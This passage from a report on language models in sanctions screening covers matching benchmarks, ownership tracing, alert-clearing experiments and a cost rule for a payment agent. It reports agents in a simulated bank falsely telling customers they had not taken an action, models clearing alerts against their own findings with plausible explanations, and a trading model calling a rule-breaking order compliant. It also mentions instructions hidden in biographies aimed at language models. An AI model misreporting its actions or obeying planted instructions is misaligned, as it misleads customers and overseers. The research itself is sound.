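The study covered a larger and a smaller model from each of four families: Claude (Anthropic), Llama (Meta), Mistral (Mistral AI) and Nova (Amazon). Each model saw a few worked examples and then scored every pair from 0 to 100. For comparison, the researchers ran four standard fuzzy matching methods. One counts changed letters, another gives extra weight to the start of a name, and two compare words regardless of order. They also ran a stronger method, the weighted ratio, which chooses among several others based on the lengths of the two texts. Before using it, they tidied the text, for example by changing "ltd" to "limited".

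The weighted ratio was the best fuzzy method overall. On average across thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger language models produced 92 percent fewer false positives than the weighted ratio did and found 11 percent more true matches. The smaller models produced 80 percent fewer false positives than the weighted ratio and found as many true matches as the larger models. These percentages are relative, so if the weighted ratio found 80 of 100 true matches, the language models would find about 89.

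Much of the language models' advantage in finding true matches disappeared once the text was tidied, which a simple program can do. The models found 40 percent more true matches than the average fuzzy method on untidied text, but only about 17 percent more after tidying. Tidying would also have been enough to match "SIS DOO" with "SIS d.o.o.", which Apple failed to do. The models' advantage in avoiding false positives hardly changed, so it probably reflects a real ability to notice that "Haven Banking Co." is a different bank.

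The language models were also much less sensitive to the threshold, because most of their scores were close to 0 or 100. The fuzzy methods gave true and false close matches similar scores on average, which is why no threshold was satisfactory in the Veslenko example. But a score near 0 or 100 can still be wrong, and changing the threshold may not fix the error. If a model gives a sanctioned company a score of 3, lowering the threshold from 95 to 80 won't catch it.

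Better name matching can't remove every false alert either, because clearing Sergio Ramirez would still require a birth date or some other detail.

### Sending only the hard cases to the slower model

Language models were far slower than fuzzy matching. The larger ones took about three minutes on average to compare 400 pairs, while the fuzzy methods took about seven milliseconds. At that speed, a language model would need about 75 minutes to check one payee against 10,000 list entries one at a time.

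Allen and Hatfield therefore tested a cascade, which uses the quick methods first:

1. If the two texts are identical, the score is 100.
2. If they differ, the software calculates the weighted ratio. A result below 45 becomes 0, and a result above 98 becomes 100.
3. The language model scores everything in between.

The cascade cut the larger models' average time by 45 percent, to 99 seconds, with almost no change in accuracy. Using only the fastest of these models reduced the average to 49 seconds. The cascade should save more time in real screening, where nearly every pair is unrelated and the first two steps would rule it out.

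The lower limit is the riskier one because a name in Cyrillic shares almost no characters with its Latin spelling. Its weighted ratio would probably fall below 45, and the cascade would clear it before it reached a language model. Microsoft's screening missed names of this kind. The researchers chose the limits of 45 and 98 based on results in their own data, so a bank would have to set its own.

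The study could not show how serious this problem is, because it left out people's names and took its companies and addresses from ten countries that use the Roman alphabet. Among the names on OFAC's lists that need transliteration, the most common are from Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. All eight models the study tested came out before September 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

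### OpenSanctions Pairs

A larger test, *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026), includes people's names and several alphabets. It contains 755,540 pairs of records from OpenSanctions, an organisation that combines sanctions lists, registers of politicians and other public data into one database. The records come from 293 sources in 45 jurisdictions. The task is to decide whether both records in a pair describe the same person, company, ship or other entity. OpenSanctions' analysts had already decided most of the pairs in their ordinary work.

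The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of claimed matches that are real) and recall (the share of real matches that the system finds). The scores are inflated because 77 percent of the pairs are matches, so a program that always answered "same" would score 87. About a third of the pairs are also easy to label, because OpenSanctions' software merged them automatically after an analyst merged two related records.

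The next table shows results for models that got instructions but no worked examples. Errors are per 1,000 pairs.

| System | F1 | False matches | Missed matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "same" | 87.0 | 231 | 0 |
| OpenSanctions' rule-based matcher | 91.3 | 141 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5 | 6 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 97.8 | 30 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.5 | 13 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 99.0 | 9 | 7 |

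OpenSanctions set a low threshold for its rule-based matcher to avoid missing true matches, so the matcher makes many false ones. In one case, it gave a score of 0.98 out of 1 to two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who had the same name but different national identity numbers and fathers' names.

Language models rarely make that mistake, but they miss real matches for two main reasons. They sometimes fail to recognise a name written in another alphabet, and they treat small data-entry errors, such as a date that is one day out, as proof that the records describe different people. The second problem arises partly because the researchers told the models to look for conflicts between records.

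GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did better than the newer GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Its lead over GPT-5.2 Pro is too small to mean much, because GPT-5.2 Pro was tested on only 800 pairs. But Opus missed 61 matches per 1,000 pairs, nearly nine times as many as GPT-4o, so a bank can't assume that a newer model will be safer. Most of the source data is public, and some models may have seen it in training.

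### Why F1 is a poor score for sanctions

F1 treats a false match and a miss as equally bad, but under strict liability a miss usually costs a bank more.

Smith and colleagues also used a program to improve the models' instructions automatically. This raised DeepSeek's F1 score from 97.8 to 98.2 but lowered its recall from 99.3 to 97.9 percent, so it missed about three times as many real matches. Llama-3.1-8B's F1 score also rose, while the share of real matches it missed grew from about 1.3 to 6 percent.

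Suppose a bank has 100,000 alerts, of which 1 in 500 is genuine, and each system in the table has the same error rates on these alerts as on OpenSanctions Pairs.

| Who does the first review | False alerts left for people | Sanctioned parties wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based matcher | About 61,500 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | About 3,900 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 2,600 | 15.9 |

Replacing the rules with GPT-4o seems worthwhile. It spares people from reviewing more than 57,000 false alerts and, on average, wrongly clears less than one more sanctioned party than the rules do. Replacing GPT-4o with Opus avoids only 1,300 more reviews and wrongly clears 14 more sanctioned parties.

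Results in practice would differ, partly because a payment message usually contains less information than a list entry. Clearing an alert also requires following the bank's written policy, and *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) tests this directly.

### Two models with opposed roles

OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* describes a process for merging records that does not rely on a single language model. Conventional software first proposes a pair of records. One language-model system, acting as an analyst, decides whether they match, and a separate one, acting as a senior reviewer, looks for reasons to reject that decision. If the two disagree, a person decides.

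Both get written instructions about the kind of list they are working on. The instructions for terrorist groups warn that the Real IRA and the Provisional IRA are separate organisations. The instructions for senior politicians warn that the CIA's list of world leaders is often out of date.

In one case, the analyst model proposed merging two records of a Chinese politician because the name in Chinese characters, birth month and ethnicity all matched. The reviewer model flagged that one record listed him as a National People's Congress delegate for Ningxia and the other for Gansu, a different province. The pair was then referred to a person.

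In another case, conventional software gave a similarity score of 0.97 to two records of deputy municipal councillors in Austria, one for the village of Schlins and the other for Schruns. A language model correctly classified them as different.

These are good examples, but OpenSanctions gives no error rates for the system. It admits that its models have struggled to recognise that a defence minister can later become prime minister. The system also catches an error only if the two models disagree, so if both fail to match two spellings of the same man's name, nobody will review the mistake.

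Because the models depend on descriptive text, a sanctioned person could mislead them in new ways, such as paying someone to improve his Wikipedia page or hiding an instruction to language models in an official biography. OpenSanctions expects someone to try hiding an instruction eventually. It relies mainly on official sources and keeps links to them so that a person can check a decision later. A payment agent that reads a supplier's own website would be easier to fool.

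### What British firms' systems miss

Most firms' screening tools still fail in simpler ways. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, has assessed more than 150 firms since February 2022 and tested some of their screening systems with names from the UK Sanctions List. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) reports that 90 percent of the alerts identified the right party when the test used exact names, and 75 percent did when the names had small changes such as a different spelling.

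As the FCA words them, these percentages are shares of the alerts that the systems raised, not detection rates. They would leave out any name that raised no alert, so firms may have caught fewer than 90 percent of the exact names.

Some systems failed before making any useful comparison because they excluded one-word names or names containing digits, or could not handle names longer than their character limit. In others, a title such as "General" could lower the match score enough to prevent an alert. Several firms had to ask their software supplier why their system had missed a name. Adding a language model at the end of such a system would not help, because the model would never receive the missed names.

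Bad customer data could also mislead a language model. The FCA found some records with missing birth dates and others with placeholders. A model that checks for conflicting details can ignore a blank, but it may treat a placeholder such as 1 January 1900 as evidence that the customer is not the person on the sanctions list.

Few firms learn much from their own screening results, because true matches are rare. The FCA says that among firms with automated or repeat screening, 95 percent had found no sanctioned customers since 2022, and 98 percent had found no true matches in the payments they screened. Unless such a firm tests its filter with dummy transactions, it can't tell whether it found no matches because it has no sanctioned customers or because the filter is broken.

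The FCA also found that some firms struggled to trace owners through several layers of companies or to interpret complicated forms of control, but it gave no success rate.

### Companies whose names have nothing in common

Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, measured how often a company's name reveals its parent. The data come from US government contracts, for which suppliers must report their ultimate parent. Gupta removed companies that named themselves as their parent and some obvious errors, which left 13,716 true links between a company and its parent. Gupta then added three false links for each true one, for a total of 54,864 pairs.

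He divided the links by how similar the two names were, not counting shared common words such as "Holdings" or "International". The table shows how many true links two methods found. The first compares three-letter sequences, and the second uses MiniLM, a small language model that turns text into numbers representing its meaning.

| The two names | Share of true links | Found by letter sequences | Found by MiniLM |
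|---|---|---|---|
| Are the same after tidying | 55.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Share a distinctive word | 21.5% | 49.9% | 64.3% |
| Share no distinctive word | 23.5% | 4.2% | 4.7% |

The last row includes pairs such as Blue Aerospace and its parent HEICO. An analyst couldn't tell from the names that one owns the other, and would have to know it already or find it in a company filing. The same is true of Corvane and its holding company.

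True links can be missed even before the comparison. The data cover 114,230 organisations, which could form more than 6.5 billion pairs, so software normally picks out plausible pairs first. Gupta tried seven ways of doing this, including names that sound alike, shared addresses and similarity as measured by MiniLM. Together they picked out 13 million pairs, but these included only 6.8 percent of the true links between names with no distinctive word in common. The rest never reached the matching step, where a better model might have recognised them.

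Name matching could be expected to fail on these pairs, since Gupta chose them for their dissimilar names, but they make up nearly a quarter of the true links. To check that they were not just errors in the data, he used the schedules of subsidiaries that companies listed on American stock markets file. He found 64 percent of the dissimilar links he could check in these schedules. When he compared the same companies with the wrong parents' schedules, only 0.16 percent matched.

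Addresses did not solve the problem because only 5.9 percent of the parent companies had won a government contract themselves, and the data contained no address for the rest. Many parents exist only to hold shares in other companies, as Corvane's parent does.

In an early version of the benchmark, a model reached an F1 of 88 on the pairs with dissimilar names by learning that parent companies lacked addresses. This worked because the true links joined a subsidiary to a parent, while the false ones joined two subsidiaries. A sanctions test could have the same flaw. If most of its blocked companies had owners in the British Virgin Islands, a model could score well by treating any link to the islands as suspicious, and it would then stop payments to honest companies there.

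Tracing sanctioned owners should be harder than Gupta's task. The suppliers in Gupta's data told the government who their parents were, while a sanctioned owner has reason to hide. The data also record only the ultimate parent, without the companies in between or the ownership percentages needed to apply the 50 Percent Rule.

Gupta did not test any large language model or make any claim about how many of these links one might have learned in training. A current model may well have learned that HEICO owns Blue Aerospace. It is much less likely to have learned who owns a small parts dealer in Dubai, and what it learned may be out of date.

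### Is there any test of tracing owners?

As of December 2026, no public test appears to measure whether a language model or AI agent can apply OFAC's 50 Percent Rule or find the real owners of a company that a sanctioned person is hiding behind. A few studies test related skills.

*Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (Capozzi and Helbing, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about Swiss companies. The researchers turned about seven million official notices, in German, French and Italian, into a network linking companies, people and events. The agent searches this network with a fixed set of tools and can retry failed searches a limited number of times. On 60 questions that the researchers wrote and checked themselves, it averaged 0.83 out of 1 for correctness. The best system that searched only the text of the notices scored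 0.26.

This result is encouraging for an agent that has to search company registers, especially since the test used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. But the questions covered topics such as registered addresses, closures and people's connections to companies, and did not require adding up shareholdings. The Swiss notices also give companies an official number but have no equivalent for people, so an agent could confuse two shareholders with the same name.

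The test closest to OFAC's rule uses ownership data from a European central bank. Nishat, Coletta and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as who ultimately controls a given company, in *Aligning Knowledge Graphs and Language Models for Factual Accuracy*. In the bank's data, X controls Y if X owns more than 50 percent of Y, counting all shares held by other companies that X controls. OFAC's rule also counts a controlled company's whole stake.

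The definition would still give the wrong answer in some sanctions cases. It requires more than half, while OFAC requires only half. It also requires a single controller, so it would exclude a company in which two unrelated blocked persons each own 25 percent.

The researchers trained three small open models on facts from the bank's data and tested them on about 13,000 questions. The models answered 38 to 77 percent exactly right, and 49 to 90 percent when they also got a numerical summary of the company's place in the ownership network. The smallest model did best both times, which suggests the test depended more on remembering the training data than on reasoning about ownership. The questions also covered simpler matters, such as who owns shares in a company or holds a position there, and the researchers reported no separate score for control.

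In one of its examples, a company called BetaCorp controls AlphaCorp, which controls a subsidiary called Beta Corp Spa. A model confused the two similar names and so wrongly concluded that AlphaCorp was at the top of the chain. If BetaCorp were blocked and AlphaCorp were not on any sanctions list, that mistake would hide the sanctioned owner.

*AMLBench* (2026) uses a current model, GPT-6 Astra, but its agent traces cryptocurrency payments between digital wallets in 24 real incidents and doesn't look for shareholders.

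Even a perfect name matcher would miss Corvane, so GPT-4o's 99 percent score on OpenSanctions Pairs is not evidence that a model can handle that case.

Researchers could easily build part of a proper test by inventing thousands of shareholdings, calculating the answers with the three-step procedure described earlier, and comparing a model's answers with those results. They should include stakes of exactly 50 percent and chains broken by a 49 percent stake. But an agent can use a short program to do this arithmetic, so a good score would show little about how well it can find the shareholdings, which is harder.

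Testing that work requires real companies whose owners are hidden but known to the people marking the test. Such cases mostly become public when the authorities expose them, as with Heritage Trust, so a model may have read the answer during training. Researchers could avoid this by giving the agent only documents from before the exposure, with the names changed. They would also need cases in which the documents don't establish who owns the company and the right answer is "unknown".

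## A pre-registered test of language models clearing sanctions alerts

First-level review requires matching records and following a written policy, and some banks already use AI for parts of it. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says AI agents have halved the time it takes to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*).

*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, by Mehmet Murat Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, measures how often language models let sanctioned people through when they review alerts. Huyut pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and statistical tests before running any model on the test data. This made it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards, which mattered when a mistake was found in the data.

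### The customers, the policy and the reviewers

Huyut built a watchlist from the UK and EU sanctions lists as they stood on 4 November 2026. It had 7,103 entries, each for a person with at least one recorded date of birth and one name in Latin letters. Many people were on both lists, so the entries covered only 5,296 people. The plan also included the SDN List, but the study's computer could not reach OFAC's download server that day.

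To avoid using real records, Huyut invented 12,200 customers. Of these, 1,200 were listed persons, recorded as a Turkish bank might record them. A sixth kept the exact listed name. The others had an alias, a Turkish spelling of an Arabic name (such as "Abdurrahman" for "Abd al-Rahman"), a Turkish version of a Cyrillic name, words missing or in a different order, or typing errors. Half had a date of birth that matched the list, and the rest had a small discrepancy, such as a swapped day and month.

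The other 11,000 customers were innocent. Some shared a listed person's name but were at least five years older or younger. Others shared a listed person's date of birth and had a similar family name. The rest had common Turkish names or random combinations of names from the lists.

Fuzzy matching raised an alert whenever a customer's name scored at least 85 out of 100 against a listed name. The reviewer then applied a 291-word policy, which allows it to clear an alert only on clear evidence that the customer is someone else. Two kinds of evidence count:

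- The customer's date of birth conflicts with every date on the list entry. A swapped day and month, a year that is off by one, or one wrong digit in the day is not a conflict.
- The customer's name is different from every name and alias on the entry. Differences in spelling, transliteration or word order don't make a name different, and neither does a missing part.

A different nationality is not enough by itself. The reviewer must escalate everything else.

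DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3.8 Flash Next and Gemma 4 31B reviewed the alerts. All three are open-weight language models, which a bank can download and run itself. This matters in Turkey, where banks must keep their main information systems in the country. For each alert, the model received the policy, the customer's record and the full list entry. It returned a judgement on the name, another on the date, a decision and a reason.

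Three simple rules served as baselines on the same alerts. The escalate-all rule cleared nothing. The exact-date rule escalated only customers whose date of birth exactly matched the one on the list. The date-clause rule cleared customers whose dates conflicted under the policy and escalated everyone else, because it could not assess names.

| Reviewer | Innocent customers escalated, per 1,000 screened | Listed persons not escalated | Listed persons not escalated, leaving out 21 faulty records |
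|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate-all rule | 135.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Exact-date rule | 24.4 | 49.1% | About 48% |
| Date-clause rule | 24.4 | 1.8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16.9 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 7.0 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.6 | 1.5% | 1.6% |

The miss rates cover the 1,117 listed persons whose own list entry raised an alert.

The models saved work mainly on innocent customers who shared a listed person's date of birth and had a similar but not identical family name. The date-clause rule had to escalate all of them, whereas a model could use the difference in family name to clear them. Of the 1,653 innocent customers who raised an alert, the date-clause rule escalated 298 and Gemma escalated 7.

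### A data error that reversed the safety result

Huyut set a safety test in advance. A model passed if its miss rate was no more than 2 percentage points above the date-clause rule's, even at the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval. All three models passed.

But the date-clause rule missed 20 listed people, which didn't make sense. It applied the date clause perfectly, and no listed person was supposed to have a conflicting date, so it should have escalated all of them.

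Huyut traced these misses to the program that generated the customers. It created some of the small discrepancies by changing one digit of the day of birth. If the new day was 0 or above 28, the program used the 18th instead, so a birthday on the 31st became the 18th, which counts as a conflict under the policy. The fault affected 21 listed persons, 20 of whom had raised an alert on their own entry.

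The date-clause rule cleared all 20 faulty records, as the policy required. DeepSeek and Gemma escalated all 20 and Qwen escalated 19, so the models passed the safety test by disobeying the policy. Without those records, the rule missed none of the remaining 1,097 listed persons, while DeepSeek missed 21, Qwen 24 and Gemma 17. The upper ends of the models' confidence intervals rose to 2.9, 3.2 and 2.5 percentage points respectively, and all three failed the test.

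The models' failure to follow the policy might have helped a real bank. The 20 customers were listed persons with a wrong birth date on file, and OFAC penalises a bank for paying such a person even if the bank's policy was to clear him. The date-clause rule's perfect score depends on no listed person having a badly wrong birth date in the bank's records, but people lie about their age, and the FCA has found placeholder birth dates in British firms' data. Still, 20 accidental cases are too few to show that the models can judge well when to ignore a policy.

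Two faulty records in the pilot had already raised the rule's miss rate from zero to 1.8 percent, but nobody investigated. Huyut used Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code to write the experiment's code and later to trace the fault. Huyut now recommends including a rule that should make no mistakes and explaining any miss before the main run. A bank testing its own screening agent could do the same.

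### Three ways to break a written policy

The next table shows why each model missed listed persons, leaving out the faulty records.

| Model | Missed | Said the dates conflicted | Said the names were different | Cleared the alert against its own findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 21 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen | 24 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| Gemma | 17 | 6 | 11 | 0 |

Huyut's policy instructed models to ignore certain date differences, but DeepSeek still usually treated them as conflicts. Smith and colleagues saw the same weakness in pairwise matching, but they had told their models to look for conflicts. A written exception evidently doesn't always override how a model usually identifies mismatches.

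This problem is hard to see in overall accuracy. All three models judged the date correctly in at least 98.3 percent of alerts, but DeepSeek missed 3.6 percent of the listed persons with a small date discrepancy, compared with 0.2 percent of those whose dates agreed. Most alerts don't involve an exception, so a bank needs to test the exceptions in its policy separately.

Gemma's main mistake was to call a reordered or mistyped name a different name. It made the most name errors of any model, and also saved the most work. Applying the policy takes more judgement here, because it can specify that spelling differences don't matter, but the reviewer still has to decide whether "Veslenko" and "Vaslenka" are two spellings of one surname or two surnames. Gemma's misses and its very low number of false alarms probably both come from its readiness to decide that two names are different.

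In 17 of Qwen's 24 misses, its own findings gave no ground for clearing the alert. It usually judged the name to be a variant and the date to be compatible, which meant it had to escalate under the policy, but it cleared the customer anyway. A supervisor who read only the explanation would have found nothing wrong with it.

A program can catch this mistake by escalating an alert whenever neither of the model's findings permits clearing it. This check would have cut Qwen's misses from 24 to 7.

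Other experiments have found similar gaps between what models write and what they do. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested agents in a simulated bank and found that in 26 percent of rule violations, the agent falsely told the customer that it had not taken the action. Typically, it processed a late request to cancel a loan and then said that the deadline had passed. The customer's follow-up message was scripted as if the agent had refused, which may have encouraged these denials.

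A correct decision can also come with a poor explanation. In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models written rules and case facts, and found that about 40 percent of correct decisions came with incomplete or inconsistent grounds. Their standard is strict, since an argument that is enough to reach the answer can still count as incomplete. The best of the 18 automated evaluators they tested ranked a complete explanation above an incomplete one about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

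Enzer and colleagues advise firms to have agents record their reasoning. These results suggest that the record is useful mainly if a person or program compares it with the decision and the customer's data.

### Listed persons the name search never found

The name search missed more listed persons than any model did. Fuzzy matching failed to raise an alert on the correct entry for 83 of the 1,200, and 62 of those 83 had a Turkish spelling of an Arabic name. Huyut also tried adding a second search, which uses a small language model similar to MiniLM and can compare names in different alphabets.

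| How the customer's name differed | Found by fuzzy matching | Found with the second search added |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name, alias, or words reordered or missing | 100% | 100% |
| Typing errors | 99% | 99.5% |
| Turkish version of a Cyrillic name | 90.5% | 96% |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic name | 69% | 74% |

The second search found 22 more listed persons but raised 1,560 more alerts, or about 71 for each additional person. This gained the date-clause rule almost nothing, because the rule cleared any alert with a low fuzzy score and all the new alerts had low scores. The models could judge each new alert on its merits, but without the faulty records, their other misses cancelled out this advantage.

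A Turkish bank that relies on fuzzy matching would therefore do better to fix its search before replacing its reviewers.

### Dates by fixed rule, names by model

Huyut proposes, but did not test, having a program compare the dates and the model judge only the names. The model could clear an alert on the name alone only if it was confident and the two names were not close transliterations of each other.

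The published misses allow a rough estimate of how well this would work. If a program had decided every date and blocked decisions that contradicted the model's own findings, only the name errors would remain: 3 misses for DeepSeek, 1 for Qwen and 11 for Gemma. These are about 0.3, 0.1 and 1 percent of the listed persons, probably low enough to pass the original safety test. The estimate assumes that the models would judge names the same way if that were their only task and, as before, that no listed person has a badly wrong date on file.

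Huyut's simulated bank provides more evidence that models shouldn't do date calculations. The study used the same three models and an older version of DeepSeek, each with five arrangements of tools and instructions. One rule gave customers 14 days to cancel a loan. In every arrangement, the models handled only 67 to 71 percent of cancellation cases correctly, largely because they miscounted the days. Having a second copy of the model check each action cut overall violations from 9.6 to 6.4 percent but made no difference to the cancellation cases, presumably because the second copy miscounted too.

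The models did much better when the rule required no arithmetic. Some cases required them to screen a payee and hold the transfer if there was a match. They made almost no mistakes on these cases when given the bank's whole manual, and got 90 percent right when they had to search the manual for the relevant section.

Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, tested a similar division of labour using a rule engine called FrameX. With reasoning switched off, a model working alone decided 10 of 30 conversations correctly. When it only interpreted the answers and the engine applied the rules, all 30 decisions were correct. With reasoning switched on, a model working alone did about as well as the combined system in conversations of up to 48 questions, but at 64 questions it got only 39 of 60 right.

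Huyut's policy has only two grounds for clearing an alert, so a reasoning model might apply it well without a program. The program is still useful because it compares two dates with almost no compute and gives the same answer every time.

### Checking the alerts the model cleared

Second-level reviewers never see the alerts that the model cleared, which include every miss, so Huyut recommends that people review a sample of them.

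EU law may require something like this. From July 2027, a new anti-money-laundering regulation will allow firms to use AI to decide whether to take on or keep a customer only if the decision is "subject to meaningful human intervention". A model that saves work by escalating fewer alerts also makes more decisions that no human sees.

But a random sample would rarely find a miss in a real bank. In the earlier example, 1 in 500 of the 100,000 alerts is genuine. If the model wrongly cleared 1.5 percent of the genuine ones, there would be 3 misses among nearly 100,000 cleared alerts. A reviewer who checked 1,000 cleared alerts at random would have about a 3 percent chance of finding a miss.

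It would be better to choose the sample based on why the model cleared each alert. If a program handles the dates, people can concentrate on alerts that the model cleared on the name alone. In the experiment, this would have left about 300 of Gemma's cleared customers to check, of which 11 were listed.

Reviewers can also find a model's errors in alerts about innocent customers. A model that treats a reordered name as a different name has misapplied the policy, even if the customer's date of birth shows that he is not the sanctioned person. The bank could also add dummy cases to the queue to measure the model's miss rate directly.

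### Would stronger models do better?

Stronger models would probably do better, but nobody appears to have published this test with one. Huyut's three models are of moderate size and ran with reasoning switched off. Reasoning might prevent many date errors and contradictory decisions, but it can cause other problems. Huyut dropped a fourth model, GLM-5.3, because it gave a usable decision on only 59 percent of the pilot alerts it reviewed. Its hidden reasoning had used up the space for its answer.

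The experiment has other limits. A program generated the name variants, and real ones may be harder. About a tenth of the customers were listed, a far higher share than at any bank, so the balance between misses and saved work would be very different in practice. The test also covered only people, so it doesn't show how well the models would handle alerts about companies.

The closest earlier study, *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-4o on 11,846 real cases from the payment service TikTok Pay, each a possible watchlist match. Only 156 were true matches. Working alone, GPT-4o missed 46 of them and wrongly confirmed about 35 percent of the false matches.

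The researchers then built an agent on GPT-4o that could ask the company's compliance experts for help. It missed 17 true matches when it could ask up to 1,000 questions, and 9 with no limit, when it asked 3,121. The agent took less than half a minute per case, compared with about 12 minutes for human experts. Its miss rates are much higher than those in Huyut's study, but GPT-4o is an older model, the records were real, and there was no fixed written policy. The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered most.

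*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on a different set of written financial rules, such as a 10 percent limit on daily price changes, by having them trade in a simulated stock market. The software rejected 8.9 percent of GPT-6 Astra's orders, 11.5 percent of Claude Fable's and 18.9 percent of Kimi K3's, in some cases because the trader lacked the cash or shares. Some of the instructions pushed the models to maximise profit, so these rates don't carry over to reviewing alerts. Missing information doesn't seem to explain most of the rejections, since the rates were 7.8 percent for Astra and 12.3 percent for Fable in a comparison where they saw the full account figures.

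An older model in the same study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, made a mistake much like Qwen's. It wrote that a share's price had risen 15.4 percent, well over the 10 percent limit, then tried to sell at that price and described the order as compliant.

Luo and colleagues also had models audit 256 of that trader's orders, half of which broke a rule or exceeded the account's resources. Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 of the 128 bad orders when it was given only the rules, the account and the order. It approved 19 when it was also given the trader's explanation, and 2 when it was given the explanation and told to check the order explicitly. The effect was not clear in the other three models, but a bank that uses a second model to review cleared alerts should probably give it the customer's data without the first model's explanation, or at least tell it to check the facts independently.

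## One doubtful payment: when an AI agent should pay, ask, escalate or refuse

The models in these tests could only clear an alert or pass it on. An agent that can spend a company's money has more choices, and a wrong one can do the company or an innocent supplier far more harm than wasting an analyst's time would.

In this hypothetical example, the Ohio importer's agent has to pay $40,000 by Friday to Orvessa Valves, a supplier in Cyprus. Orvessa's shareholder register, dated last week, lists four shareholders: a man on the SDN List with 30 percent, a trust with 25 percent, and two local engineers who together hold the other 45 percent. Neither engineer is on any sanctions list. Nobody at the importer knows who benefits from the trust.

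Whether the 50 Percent Rule blocks Orvessa depends on who has an interest in the trust. If no blocked person does, blocked ownership is 30 percent and the rule doesn't block Orvessa. If the trust holds its shares for any blocked person, the total is 55 percent and the payment is illegal. The agent can't clear Orvessa by checking the engineers more carefully, since they own less than half.

### Six things the agent could do

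| Option | When it makes sense | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | The evidence rules out a blocked interest | A breach, even if the search was careful |
| Ask for documents | A document could settle or narrow the doubt | A false but reassuring reply |
| Hold and escalate | The agent can't settle the doubt itself | Delay, and a reviewer who knows no more than the agent |
| Refuse | The firm decides that the remaining risk is too high | An honest supplier goes unpaid |
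| Block and report | Information shows that a blocked person has an interest | Only OFAC can release the money, even if the suspicion was wrong |
| Seek a licence | The payment is or may be forbidden, but there is a good reason to make it | The answer comes too late to be useful |

Paying and blocking are the hardest actions to undo, so the agent shouldn't do either on a guess. In its March 2026 advisory, OFAC says property must be blocked when "information shows" that a blocked person retains an interest in it. If the property is outside the United States and no US person holds it, the firm should instead avoid any dealings in it that OFAC hasn't authorised.

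Refusing is easier to reverse than paying, but it leaves the debt in place. The importer already has the valves and still owes $40,000 for them. If Orvessa turns out to be blocked, that debt is probably blocked property, so the importer can't simply keep the money.

An agent that holds the payment and asks questions can still pay, escalate or refuse later. This also fits OFAC's advice to consider escalating such cases before acting. But an agent that escalated every payment would be useless, so it needs a way to decide which doubts are worth a person's time.

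### A decision rule with a review option

Statisticians have a standard answer to this problem, called Chow's rule after a paper from 1970. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, describe a program that sorts cases into classes and may decline to answer for a fixed fee. If a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs 0.2, the program should answer only when it is more than 80 percent sure. (Researchers call declining "rejection", which has nothing to do with rejecting a payment.)

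For a payment, the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let *p* be the chance that paying is a breach, *L* the cost of a breach, *F* the cost of refusing a lawful payment, and *c* the cost of a review. Assume for now that the reviewer always finds the right answer. The expected costs are then:

- *pL* for paying
- (1 − *p*)*F* for refusing
- *c* for escalating

Paying is cheaper than escalating when *p* is below *c*/*L*, and refusing is cheaper than escalating when *p* is above 1 − *c*/*F*. Between those two thresholds, the agent should escalate.

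Suppose a breach costs $400,000, which covers the statutory maximum penalty of $377,700 plus legal fees. A wrongful refusal costs $2,000 in late fees and the search for another supplier. A review costs $50, or about 75 minutes of an analyst's time at $40 an hour. The agent should then pay if the chance of a breach is below 1 in 8,000 and refuse if it is above 97.5 percent.

These costs are guesses, and the limits move when they change:

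| Costs | Pay below | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1 in 8,000 | 97.5% |
| A breach costs $50,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 97.5% |
| A wrongful refusal costs $20,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 99.75% |
| The review also causes five days' delay at $100 a day | About 1 in 730 | 72.5% |

Orvessa falls well inside the range for escalation on any of these assumptions. If the chance that a blocked person is behind the trust is only 2 percent, paying has an expected cost of $8,000 and refusing $1,960, compared with $50 for a review. Review is still the least expensive option at 20 percent. The agent therefore needs only good reason to think that the chance lies between the limits, rather than a precise estimate.

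The review option also protects honest suppliers. If the agent could only pay or refuse, it would do best to refuse whenever *p* exceeded *F*/(*L* + *F*), or about 1 in 201, so it would turn away a supplier it thought 99 percent likely to be lawful.

Asking Orvessa for the trust deed takes little effort, so the agent should normally do that while the payment is on hold. But the reply will seldom be enough to release the money. If the agent starts with a 10 percent chance of a breach, lowering it to 1 in 8,000 requires evidence that an honest supplier would be almost 900 times more likely to produce than a blocked one. A signed denial, like the one IPI Partners received about Kerimov's money, is much weaker evidence than that.

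### Why the same model can be safe in one place and not another

The chance that a cleared alert is a breach depends on how many real matches there were to begin with. Take a model that misses 2 percent of listed parties and escalates 5 percent of innocent ones. This is close to Qwen3.8 Flash Next's record in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*

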